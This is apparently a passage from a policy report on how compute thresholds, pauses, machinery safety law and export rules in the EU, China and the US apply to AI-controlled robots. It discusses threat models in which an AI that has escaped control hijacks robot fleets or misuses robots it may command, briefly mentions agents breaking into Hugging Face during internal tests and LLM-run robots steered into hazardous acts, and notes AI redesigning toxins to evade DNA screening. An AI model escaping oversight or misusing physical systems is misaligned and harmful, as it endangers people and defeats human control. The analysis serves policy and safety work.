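A robot action model can fall below all these thresholds and still control a powerful machine. The largest robot models have typically used about 1% of the computation of frontier models, as Epoch AI found in the comparison described earlier. If a frontier model takes 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the figure for Grok 4, then a robot action model at 1% takes:

0.01 × 5 × 10^26 = 5 × 10^24 operations

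That is half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a twentieth of the threshold in California's SB 53. In Europe, the developer might still have lighter duties, such as documentation, but only if a model that outputs joint positions counts as general-purpose. It would have no duties under SB 53.

Small models that anyone can download are further below the thresholds for training computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) in the training data. A model with 7 billion parameters, the size of the one inside Figure's Helix, would therefore take about 4.2 × 10^23 operations to train on 10 trillion tokens.

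| What the robot runs on | Training operations | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model reached over a network | 5 × 10^26 | 50 times above | 5 times above |
| A robot action model at 1% of that | 5 × 10^24 | 2 times below | 20 times below |
| A small downloaded model | 4.2 × 10^23 | 24 times below | 240 times below |

The law reaches the first robot indirectly, through the core model's developer, which has to assess severe risks and can refuse customers or cut them off. The robot's maker and owner have no duties under these thresholds. If the robot ran the small model on board instead, it could do the same job without involving a frontier developer.

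The FRONTIER Act's stricter duties apply only to companies that have both spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A robot company could therefore spend $2 billion on data from human demonstrators, train a model using 5 × 10^24 operations, and remain outside the bill.

#### Whether the gap will last

Growth in computation could close some of the gap. Epoch AI's median forecast is that the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold each year. From 5 × 10^26 in mid-2025, it would pass 10^27 by about the end of that year and 10^28 by mid-2027. Robot models that stayed at 1% of the largest run would reach the EU's threshold by about the end of 2025 and California's by mid-2027. The largest robot models of December 2026 may therefore already be near or above the EU's threshold, although a shortage of movement data could have kept them smaller.

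A company could also come under the law by adapting an existing model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's computation includes its original training and any later fine-tuning, which means further training for a particular purpose. If a company took a downloadable model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations and added 5 × 10^24 to teach it to move a robot, the total would be 5.05 × 10^26, well above the Act's threshold. The company might still avoid the law by arguing that the result was no longer a general-purpose tool, or that a company responsible for 1% of the training hadn't trained the model.

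Lawmakers could instead lower the threshold to 10^24. That would cover the robot action model in the example, but also many models that only do harmless tasks such as summarising documents. Under the FRONTIER Act, lowering the threshold would require new legislation, because the Act lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. Officials could therefore adjust the threshold if too many harmless models crossed it, but not if better training methods made a smaller model as dangerous as today's largest.

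A threshold based on computation is therefore a poor way to identify dangerous robots, because a heavy robot can kill someone while running a simple program, and a light one may be unable to even with a sophisticated program.

### Whether a pause would also stop robots

Some people want to go further than these laws and pause the development of more capable models. People disagree about whether robots would keep improving during a pause.

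The blogger Peter McCluskey thinks software is no longer the main obstacle to capable robots. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), he writes that robot software can already learn about as well as people do and mostly needs more data and computation. He considers the remaining work fairly ordinary hardware engineering, and expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade.

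If that is right, a pause might come too late to stop robots from taking over much manual work. Companies could still choose designs for mass production and train existing models for particular jobs. Some people who share this view expect robots to do at least a tenth of today's manual work by 2030, even if general AI stopped improving in 2027. They accept that a more advanced core model would help, since it could learn each new job faster.

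Sceptics doubt that robots will do so much by 2030, with or without a pause. They also point out that the effect of a pause depends on how a government carries it out. Many proposals would limit the supply of chips, which robot developers need too. Lack of data limits robotics more than lack of computation does, but companies produce some of that data in simulation, which takes a lot of computation. On this view, a limit on chips would slow robotics too, though less than it would slow language models.

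The sceptics are probably right about the direction of the effect, and McCluskey's own argument supports them. If robots mainly need more data and computation, a policy that makes computation scarce will delay them. But the effect could be small. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Computation for the robot action model above would cost about $7 million, and for the frontier model about $700 million. If a limit tripled the price of chips, the costs would rise to $21 million and $2.1 billion. A well-funded robot company could pay the extra $14 million, though heavy use of simulation would add to its bill.

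If chips are strictly rationed rather than just expensive, a company that gets none can't train the robot model however much money it has. Governments would therefore have to decide whether to give robot developers high or low priority.

A pause that only banned training runs above 10^26 operations would not affect the robot model in this example. But it would remove the chance that a more advanced core model would build better simulations or invent a faster way to train robots. How much that matters depends on whether existing software is good enough. In the tests of late 2026, the best general models could steer a simulated humanoid but couldn't make it load a washing machine, which suggests that McCluskey is too confident about existing software. The tests don't show that fixing it requires a new frontier model, because more movement data might be enough.

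A separate question is whether a pause would increase the danger by leaving the world with more robots for a later model to exploit.

### The companies' own steps

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a limited pause at the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued. The company also put off the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

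Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that a six-week delay to Anthropic's training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. One plausible reason the effect is so small is that research at Anthropic and its rivals would continue during the delay. A few days would make no practical difference to a robot factory that takes six months to build. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used it to prevent one theft of its model, a benefit the forecast doesn't measure.

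OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want the leading companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits would change over time.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

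perplexity = 1 / (typical probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next)

If a model typically gives the right word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. (The "typical" probability is a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities together and takes a root, and the "words" are often fragments.)

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on the idea and published Anthropic's own scores. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

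Kaplan's first criticism applies especially to robots. A robot action model could get much better at using tools without any change in how well it predicts text, and many robot models have no text output to score. An agreement of this kind would affect robots only through the core models that plan for them. It might even encourage companies to move research from text to physical skill, because progress there wouldn't count toward the limit.

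### Models that anyone can download

All these rules work best when developers keep their models on their own computers, because a developer can't correct or switch off a copy that somebody has downloaded. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop a company from distributing a model but couldn't retrieve copies from robots already running it.

Downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in the ability to attack computer networks was six to seven months.

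If those gaps persist, a rule that restrains only American companies with closed models would provide a delay of three to seven months. But the gaps might change during a pause. Downloadable models could catch up with the closed ones, or their progress could slow because their developers would have fewer new results to copy.

Rules on models can still have some effect on downloadable models. A developer can test a model before publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing a frontier model's weights could itself require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. But a government has only one chance to intervene, before the weights are published, and it can't undo a mistake afterward. It also needs the developer's cooperation, which American officials can't count on from a company in Beijing.

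Regulators could still restrict the use of a frontier model after it has been downloaded, because it is usually too big to run on board a robot and has to run in a data centre. They could require the data centre's owner to check its customers and shut off any dangerous ones. This would not affect the small action models that already run on board robots without an internet connection. For those, rules could only target the robot, its maker and its owner.

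## What rules on robots and other equipment can do

Governments regulated dangerous machines long before AI existed, so a robot that runs a small model on board still falls under the laws that govern saws, presses and factory arms. Those laws work well for a machine that makes the same movements every day, but much less well when a general model determines what the machine does next.

### How machine safety law works

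The manufacturer first lists the ways the machine could hurt someone, such as crushing a hand or giving an electric shock. The manufacturer then changes the design to remove the hazards it can, adds guards against others, and warns users about any that remain. Before the machine goes on sale, the manufacturer or an independent laboratory checks it against the legal requirements. If the machine still injures someone, liability law determines who pays.

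Guards depend on simple arithmetic. Many factories surround a robot arm with a light beam that stops it when someone walks through. The beam has to be far enough away that the arm stops before the person reaches it:

minimum distance = walking speed × stopping time

Safety engineers usually assume people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If the arm takes half a second to stop, the beam that triggers the stop must be at least 0.8 metres away, plus a margin for outstretched hands. Where people work right beside a robot, the maker limits its speed and force instead. The energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed, so an arm moving at half the speed hits with a quarter of the energy.

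These protections work only if the robot's ordinary software can't switch them off, so manufacturers often run the emergency stop through separate circuits.

### Robots without a fixed task

The maker of a welding arm knows where the arm will go and what it will touch, but the maker of a household humanoid doesn't know whether it will encounter a boiling kettle, a staircase or a baby. Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, as Perlo and colleagues quote it, a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". A humanoid's maker could define the task as housework and the space as the home, and the rule would then prohibit very little.

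Testing is harder too. An inspector can try every movement of a simple machine, but nobody can try every chore in every kitchen, so makers have to rely on statistics. If a robot has had no dangerous failures so far, a rule of thumb gives the number of trials needed to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below some limit:

trials needed ≈ 3 / highest acceptable failure rate

To show that its robots fail dangerously no more than once in 100,000 chores, the company would need them to do 300,000 chores in a row without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots doing 50 chores a day each would take 60 days. That is affordable, but the result covers only the software tested and homes like those in the test. If the company installs a new model the following week, strictly speaking it has to start the test again.

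An emergency stop that cuts the power makes most factory arms safe, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

Rules can also settle who pays for injuries. Perlo and colleagues ask whether the robot's maker, the software developer or whoever gave the last instruction is at fault when a new model runs on an old robot. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 settles this for self-driving cars by making an authorised company stand in for the driver. German law holds the "keeper" of a highly automated car, who is much like its owner, strictly liable for injuries. Perlo and colleagues object that this overlooks the manufacturer and the company that updates the software. But German law gives the injured person someone obvious to claim from, and the keeper can try to recover the money from the others. From December 9, 2026, new EU liability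 rules also count software as a product, so a victim may be able to sue the developer of a faulty model directly.

### Where Perlo and colleagues found gaps

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks from robots with AI into four kinds. Physical risks include accidents and deliberate attacks. Informational risks include spying on a household and giving people false information. Economic risks include lost jobs and the concentration of wealth and power among robot owners. Social risks include discrimination and emotional attachment.

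They then looked at how well American, British and EU policies covered twelve specific risks for older robots, self-driving cars and AI agents without bodies. The policies covered physical and privacy risks best. For all three technologies, they found a serious lack of rules on five risks: job losses, inequality, concentration of power, attachment to machines, and the wider transformation of society.

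Robot law may not be the right way to fill all five gaps. A warehouse worker who loses a job to a robot and a translator who loses one to a chatbot need much the same help, which would come from tax and welfare policy. The case for new robot rules is stronger for the gaps in physical safety. Perlo and colleagues found few reliable tests of how safely such robots behave and no clear answer about which regulator should be in charge. They doubt that laboratories accustomed to checking materials and locks could evaluate a robot that makes its own decisions.

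Perlo and colleagues propose that each robot pass a safety evaluation before public use, with a published description of its training and the settings it suits. Governments could then limit the robot to those settings, perhaps with the help of a signal like the one American drones must broadcast to give their identity and position. Robots would also carry a "black box" to record sensor data and, if possible, the AI's reasoning before an accident. They acknowledge that a recorder in someone's bedroom is itself a privacy risk.

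### The European Union

The Machinery Regulation takes effect on January 20, 2027, and replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It covers software and cybersecurity as well as moving parts. The farm-machinery association CEMA explains some of the duties in *The new machinery regulation is published*. A self-driving machine must stay within a defined working area, using physical borders or obstacle detection. It must also send alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it or bring it to a safe position. If the machine can learn, its maker must assess how it might behave after the sale.

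Only six categories of machinery need a test by an independent body. According to a summary by the European Parliament, one of them is safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The regulation doesn't define that phrase. Intertek (2025), a testing company, thinks it covers more than many engineers assume. A model trained once and then frozen doesn't evolve in the owner's home, though all of its behaviour came from learning. A maker might also argue that its general model only does the chores, while an ordinary circuit handles the emergency stop. If regulators accepted that, the least predictable part of the robot might not need an independent test.

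The EU's AI Act was going to add requirements for AI in machinery. In July 2026 the EU exempted machinery from direct application of most of the Act, so that manufacturers wouldn't have to follow two overlapping procedures. Under the final text (Council of the EU, 2026), the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These should apply by August 2, 2028, and include risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

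Europe's new law for machines will apply for about eighteen months before most of the special requirements for the AI inside them take effect. The general duty to make a safe machine will still apply during that time. EUROGIP cautions that the strength of the later rules depends on what the Commission writes.

### China

China released its first national standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI in February 2026. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that the system has six parts, which cover areas from computing and limbs to complete robots, their uses, and safety and ethics. More than 120 institutions and companies helped write it.

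Much of the system serves industry as well as safety. ECNS's *Humanoid robotics making big strides* (2026) reports that companies record and label training data in incompatible ways and so duplicate one another's work. Unitree's founder, who helps lead the standards committee, wanted common task definitions, common tests and safety standards to come first. Xinhua reports that a draft guide from August calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028.

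On December 2, 2026, the industry ministry announced plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoids. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) lists subjects including electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive data, record-keeping and device management. The ninth standard, on ethics, has attracted the most attention. It would require a robot to make clear that it is a robot for as long as it is on, and to have a single control that turns off its emotional mode. Designers could not encourage emotional dependence in users, and a robot would need explicit confirmation before intimate contact. Global Times adds that each robot would carry a unique, tamper-resistant identifier, which could help investigators trace it after an accident.

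These nine standards are not yet law. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) reports that the ministry is asking for comments until December 9 on whether to start the projects. Each project would then have 18 months to produce a draft, so binding rules are unlikely before the middle of 2028. The humanoid makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are among the main drafters of the ethics standard. They know the machines best, but they would also have to pay to meet any requirements they write.

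China's export controls will take effect much sooner, on December 29, 2026. Exporters will need a licence for a legged robot that meets any one of several criteria, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026). The criteria include a top speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour, a range of at least 15 kilometres, stable operation at 55°C, and radio communication. Officials will have to decide how broadly to read the radio criterion, since Wi-Fi is also a radio link.

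Finished two-legged robots are mostly exempt from China's export controls. DT Next's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* attributes this to their limited military potential, since four-legged robots are usually steadier and better outdoors. But the controls also cover software and technologies for legged robots of all kinds, including those for designing dexterous hands and coordinating swarms. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to export a humanoid than the knowledge of how to build one. Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* suggests that Beijing may also want to use its near-monopoly over many robot parts as leverage.

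### The United States

The United States has no general law on AI in robots. Freshfields points out that separate agencies regulate self-driving cars and medical devices, while states add their own laws. The biggest federal step on robots in 2026 was a trade restriction.

On July 28, the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models of listed equipment can't get the authorisation they need for import or sale. The government cited dependence on foreign suppliers, surveillance of Americans and the danger that someone could take over the robots remotely. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes one of the incidents behind the decision, in which an outsider gained access to thousands of foreign-made robots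 in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000.

The definition covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and have sensors, a network connection and software that controls them. These include humanoids and robot dogs, as well as robot vacuum cleaners and robot lawnmowers. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026) lists exclusions including fixed industrial arms, medical robots, road vehicles and drones. Drones have their own entry on the Covered List. A robot counts as American only if it is made in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components.

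The restriction does little about robots already in use. Shops can keep selling models that the FCC authorised earlier, and owners can keep using them, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*. Thompson Hine (2026) reports a separate waiver that allows software updates for existing devices until January 1, 2029. Cutting off those updates would have left security holes open in the machines that worried the government.

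Foreign makers can also apply for an exemption. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026) reports that a Swedish maker of robot mowers and an Indian maker of warehouse robots received exemptions in September. Applicants must explain their ownership and supply chains and present a plan to move production to the United States. The policy is therefore partly an attempt to attract robot factories, and it doesn't limit how many robots those factories can make.

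The U.S. House of Representatives moved in the summer to have the security risks of Chinese robots reviewed, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce department.

### Accidents, attackers and capable AI

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main aim | Effect on a capable AI that misuses a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | Preventing injury | Some, through defined working areas and a supervisor who can stop the machine |
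| EU requirements for AI in machinery | Due by August 2, 2028 | Preventing injury; human oversight | Depends on the final text |
| China's nine humanoid standards | Work plan | Preventing injury, loss of privacy and emotional dependence | No direct requirement in the published outline |
| China's export licences | Apply from December 29, 2026 | Military security and control of technology | None inside China; may slow the spread of some robots abroad |
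| US restriction on foreign robots | In force for new models | National security and domestic industry | Little, since an American robot can run the same AI |

None of these rules deals directly with a highly capable AI that deliberately misuses a robot. Safety rules mostly guard against accidents, and security rules mostly guard against foreign companies and hackers. A core model that already has permission to control a robot could misuse it without hacking it. A limit on the robot's force would still protect people, but a supervisor with a stop button would help only if they noticed the misuse in time.

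### RAND's design options

Vermeer and colleagues consider this danger in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, where the attacker can be a hostile state, a criminal or an AI that has escaped control. Much of their advice is about what a robot should be physically unable to do.

They start from a principle in computer security called least functionality, which means leaving out anything the job doesn't require. A robot that never has to pick things up wouldn't get hands, and a floor cleaner wouldn't get a powerful motor. They also prefer specialised robots to general ones on this principle, because someone who hijacks a robot vacuum cleaner can do much less with it than with a humanoid. They suggest requiring manufacturers to justify each extra ability to a regulator.

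Limits on speed, reach and torque (turning force) would make some robots safer without making them much less useful. A gardening robot, for example, can work slowly. But a robot that lifts a 70-kilogram patient has to push upwards with nearly 700 newtons, which is enough force to injure someone. Limits on its speed and grip can reduce that danger but not remove it.

Robots could also accept software updates only while resting at an authorised charging station and connected by wire, which would make it harder to alter many of them remotely. They could ignore all wireless signals except those from an authorised human controller on an encrypted channel and those from special transmitters that keep robots away from places such as oil refineries. A failing robot would give first priority to avoiding people, then to avoiding critical infrastructure, and then to going somewhere safe and shutting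 down.

These measures involve tradeoffs. The encrypted channel lets a person stop a dangerous robot, but an intruder who steals the keys can use it too. Updates by wire would still have to reach the charging stations, so an attacker might target the stations or the company that supplies them.

The wireless ban would affect robots that get their plans from a core model in a data centre even more, because it would cut them off from that model. Their makers would then want to put a capable model on board, but Vermeer and colleagues also want to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) out of robot controllers. Together, the two rules would allow only robots with narrow software. That might be the safest outcome, but it would rule out most of what companies hope to sell.

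Inspectors could check compliance with a limit on computing hardware more easily than with a ban on AGI, because there is no agreed test for AGI. At one byte per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 gigabytes of memory, while one with a trillion needs about 1,000. If a law limited household robots to 50 gigabytes of memory, they could run the small model but not the large one. The limit would become less effective over time as developers made small models more capable.

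The strictest option is to ban certain combinations of features. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that can move freely, use their hands well and run AGI on board. They think governments might need to ban these in some sensitive settings, and they would ban armed versions from all civilian use.

#### Doubts about enforcement

Vermeer and colleagues don't expect broad bans to be popular or practical, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They see few, if any, restrictions that would improve security everywhere without an economic cost. Governments and companies would first have to agree that a ban was worth that cost. Malicious builders would ignore the ban, and law-abiding ones might design robots that followed its wording but defeated its purpose.

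They also doubt that inspectors could check enough machines. If owners had illegally altered 100 out of 100,000 robots, inspectors who examined 1,000 at random would have about a 37% chance of finding none of them. Checking a new design before sale is much easier, because one examination covers every copy, but it doesn't reveal what owners do later.

They still favour acting early, while designs are easy to change. They suggest dedicated institutions, citing the agencies that made air travel safe. The example is encouraging, but aviation regulators deal with large, expensive aircraft that land at known airports. Small drones, which anyone can buy, might be a closer comparison.

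### A ban on bodies

Christopher Butler would go much further. In *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross* (Butler, 2025), he argues that embodiment makes the difference between human autonomy and total control by AI. He starts from *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project in which one branch ends in human extinction. Butler thinks that branch depends on robots. He argues that a superintelligence that could move around the world could copy itself in ways nobody could stop, so people must keep it contained and keep control of the off switch.

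He proposes an international treaty that would ban AI from having robot bodies, flying aircraft, steering ships or driving ground vehicles. The treaty would also keep AI out of power grids, water systems, communications and weapons. He worries about factory arms too, if people do not fully control them.

Butler's treaty would also keep AI away from the grid, which would be unnecessary if AI could do serious harm only through humanoids. So even Butler doesn't think a ban on robots would be enough. But his treaty could stop only the access that people grant. A model that can break into a protected company network might also get into the grid without permission, so the grid would still need good security.

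The ban on bodies is most useful against extinction, the harm that depends most on robots. Its drawbacks would be immediate, because a treaty would have to remove driverless taxis such as Waymo's to guard against a superintelligence that doesn't yet exist. Butler accepts that even safe self-driving cars would need special regulation, because a fleet controlled by a superintelligence would be equivalent to a hostile fleet.

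#### When production moves elsewhere

Binder wasn't answering Butler, but he expects production to move to wherever the rules allow it, which is in effect a reply. If some countries refuse to build robots that make more robots, the industry can grow in the others.

A rough calculation shows how much time such a refusal could buy. Suppose the countries that allow this growth start with a share *s* of the world's industry. The time they need to grow to the size of the whole world's present industry is:

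delay = doubling time × log₂(1/s)

If countries with half of the world's industry refuse, the other half would have to double once to match today's world total. If countries with 90% refuse, the remaining tenth would have to double 3.3 times, which would take a little over three years at Binder's fastest speeds, or ten years if each doubling took three. Even a very broad refusal would therefore only delay growth, as long as the remaining countries could get everything they needed.

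That condition may not hold. Chinese companies account for nearly 70% of worldwide sales of four-legged robots, according to DT Next, and China dominates the supply of many parts. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips. A treaty that included China and the main chipmaking countries could therefore cause far more delay than the formula suggests. Binder's reply is much stronger against a ban by one country than against such a treaty.

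An analyst quoted in Humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers* expected the American restriction to have a minimal overall effect on Chinese suppliers, many of which were already looking to Europe as their main market and could sell the same robots there.

Moving a factory doesn't exempt a company from rules that apply where its robots are used. EU safety law covers a robot in a Berlin kitchen whether it comes from Shenzhen or Stuttgart. Everyday injuries happen where the robot is, so rules against them can work country by country. That approach can't keep the world's robot population small, because a dangerous robot industry anywhere could eventually affect everyone.

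### Networks and armies

Rules on robots don't stop an AI from breaking into a bank's computers, deceiving a worker or stealing another company's model, but similar rules can cover other equipment that software controls. On the day the FCC listed foreign robots, it also listed foreign-made power inverters, which convert electricity from sources such as solar panels into a form the grid can use. The government feared that foreign companies could switch the inverters off remotely or that hackers could exploit their connections. An AI could exploit the same connections, so rules for pumps, switches and inverters may matter more in the next few years than rules for humanoid robots. Restricting equipment by country of origin is a crude way to protect it, though, because a badly secured American inverter is just as easy to attack.

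Military robots mostly fall outside civilian rules. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for defence, and Vermeer and colleagues would ban armed robots except in the armed forces. Reuters reports that China's defence industry is speeding up research into military uses for humanoids. An army could therefore end up with the most dangerous combination of strength, mobility, weapons and advanced AI. Armies have strict chains of command and guarded bases, but they face pressure to let machines act faster than people can check.

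International talks concentrate on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Perlo and colleagues mention a UN resolution that opened discussions on these weapons. The main expert group meets in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, and it had a mandate to report to a review conference in November 2026. That mandate covered only the elements of a possible agreement, so success would still have left governments with a treaty to negotiate and ratify. The group decides by consensus, so one military power can block it. The talks are mainly about whether people control the use of force, but unarmed robots can also do a lot of harm.

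### Checking orders for DNA

Gene synthesis screening shows how a rule can target a physical step without targeting robots or AI models. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens orders compares each sequence with known sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA, and can refuse the order.

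The check on DNA orders applies whether the customer got the idea from a frontier model, a downloaded model or a textbook. It also works when a human accomplice places the order without knowing what it is for. Unlike a rule on humanoids, it blocks a route to mass death that already exists. It is useful because many dangerous projects need the same scarce ingredient, and there are far fewer DNA suppliers than people with access to AI. Few other physical steps are as easy to check, because many harmless projects also need steel, electricity and motors.

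A capable model can still weaken the screening of DNA orders. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that their DNA no longer resembled the entries in a screening database. Updated software caught most of the redesigned sequences, but not all. A customer could also split an order between companies, or make the DNA in their own laboratory with a benchtop machine.

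Screening DNA orders works only if nearly every supplier does it, and for years companies did so mostly by choice. The United States introduced a framework in 2024 that required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. At the end of 2025, neither the United States nor the EU legally required every DNA supplier to screen, so a buyer refused by one company could try another.

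## Restricting models while robots spread

Governments could restrict the most capable core models and let robots spread under ordinary safety and liability rules. Under this models-first policy, companies could keep selling today's models, and robot makers could keep building on them. Developers would have to wait before building much more capable ones, either for a fixed period or until they could show that the next model was safe.

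The policy makes most sense as a limit on training, with strict security for the models that already exist. If a law only stopped developers from selling a stronger model, they could still train one and use it themselves, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal tests. Someone could also steal a model that was never for sale.

### Why start with models

The main reason to restrict models rather than robots is that a model can do harm without a robot. It can break into networks, pay people to run errands, or take over pumps and switches that are already in place. Limiting robots prevents hardly any of this, while limiting models makes them less able to do all of it. It also makes hijacked robots less dangerous, because a weaker model would be controlling them.

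A government also has few frontier developers to watch, but this is less of an advantage over regulating humanoids, because two companies make most of them. Companies shipped just over 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*. AgiBot made more than 43% of them and Unitree 31%. But both companies are Chinese, so only one government can easily inspect them, and many more companies make drones, robot arms and driverless cars. Robots also have far more owners than frontier models have developers.

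Another reason is that robots could bring large benefits. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research organisation for the safety of AI in the physical world, think robots could make houses, medicines and food much cheaper. Robots could also do dangerous and monotonous work, and old or disabled people could manage with less help from others. These hopes depend on robots much better than today's. If poor software is holding robots back, a policy that delays better core models would delay some of these benefits. But a robot that folds towels or picks items in a warehouse doesn't need a new frontier model.

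Supporters can also argue that society should learn from limited machines first. A robot with limited software mostly makes limited mistakes, which its maker, insurer and regulator can study before a more capable model takes over. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped at about the same time in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One pressed the emergency button after the promised staff failed to appear, and was told they were on their way.

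Nobody was hurt, and the city learned with fairly little harm that a whole fleet can fail at once and that stopping isn't always safe. But a taxi that stops by mistake reveals little about how a capable model would use a taxi to cause harm.

### A software update away

The case against the policy is that it lets robots accumulate that someone could misuse. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an adversary's control. They compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, the security term for a danger from someone who already has access. A care robot, for example, is already in the patient's bedroom.

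The expected harm depends on who the attacker is. A lone criminal could use robots to stalk, threaten or assault people remotely, and at worst might carry out one mass-casualty attack. An organised group could carry out several. A hostile state, or an AI with similar abilities that had escaped control, might find a flaw that many robots share and use it to give them all new orders at once.

Vermeer and colleagues work through an example in which robots, driverless vehicles and drones together attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. It would also destroy people's trust in robots everywhere, because nobody would know which other machines had the same flaw. The robots would vastly outnumber the officials responsible for preventing such attacks.

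The "millions" of robots counted by Vermeer and colleagues include drones, driverless vehicles and household machines, and they acknowledge that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. Only about 7,000 humanoids were sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many of the buyers were research institutions, or companies that wanted the robots for collecting training data. The danger is therefore mostly in the future, but a models-first policy would allow it to develop.

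Vermeer and colleagues think the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings. They don't conclude that robots should stop spreading, but they would keep the strictest limits for the most capable ones.

### What limits mass misuse

Parts of this scenario have already happened on a small scale. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that in February 2026 a software engineer who wanted to steer his new robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller discovered that the maker's servers gave him owner access to nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries, and he could have watched through their cameras. The manufacturer, DJI, then fixed the fault, according to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026). Separately, Barez (2026) reports in *AI robots can go rogue* that he and his colleagues steered several robots run by language models into hazardous acts.

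It is a long way from there to an attack by a million robots, and several practical limits stand in between.

Batteries limit how long an attack with robots can last. Today's legged robots run for an hour or two on a charge, and some overheat within minutes. Once the owners notice an attack, they can switch off the chargers. But an attack that lasts only a few minutes doesn't need a second charge, and driverless cars can run for hours.

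Onboard computing limits how clever a hijacked robot can be. Most robots carry only small models, so an attacker who wanted them to adapt and cooperate would have to run a larger model elsewhere and send commands over a network. The robots' owners or the network operator could cut that connection. A crude attack needs much less computing, though, because robots can cause trouble just by stopping, as the taxis in Wuhan did.

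Varied software forces an attacker to find a separate way into each type of robot. Two companies make most humanoids, so today's market offers little of this protection. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that one flaw made public in September 2025 affected two of Unitree's robot dogs and two of its humanoids, and that an attack using it could spread between nearby robots. Different brands may also come to rely on the same core model for planning, and a fault in that model would then affect all of them. An outside event can also affect many robots at once. The Los Angeles Times reports that a power outage in San Francisco caused many of Waymo's taxis to stop in December 2025.

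Physical access matters because people can lock doors, pull out plugs and push robots over. A factory robot behind a fence can't reach anyone outside it. These protections help least in a care home, where the robot is strong, the residents are frail and the robot has to get close to them to do its job.

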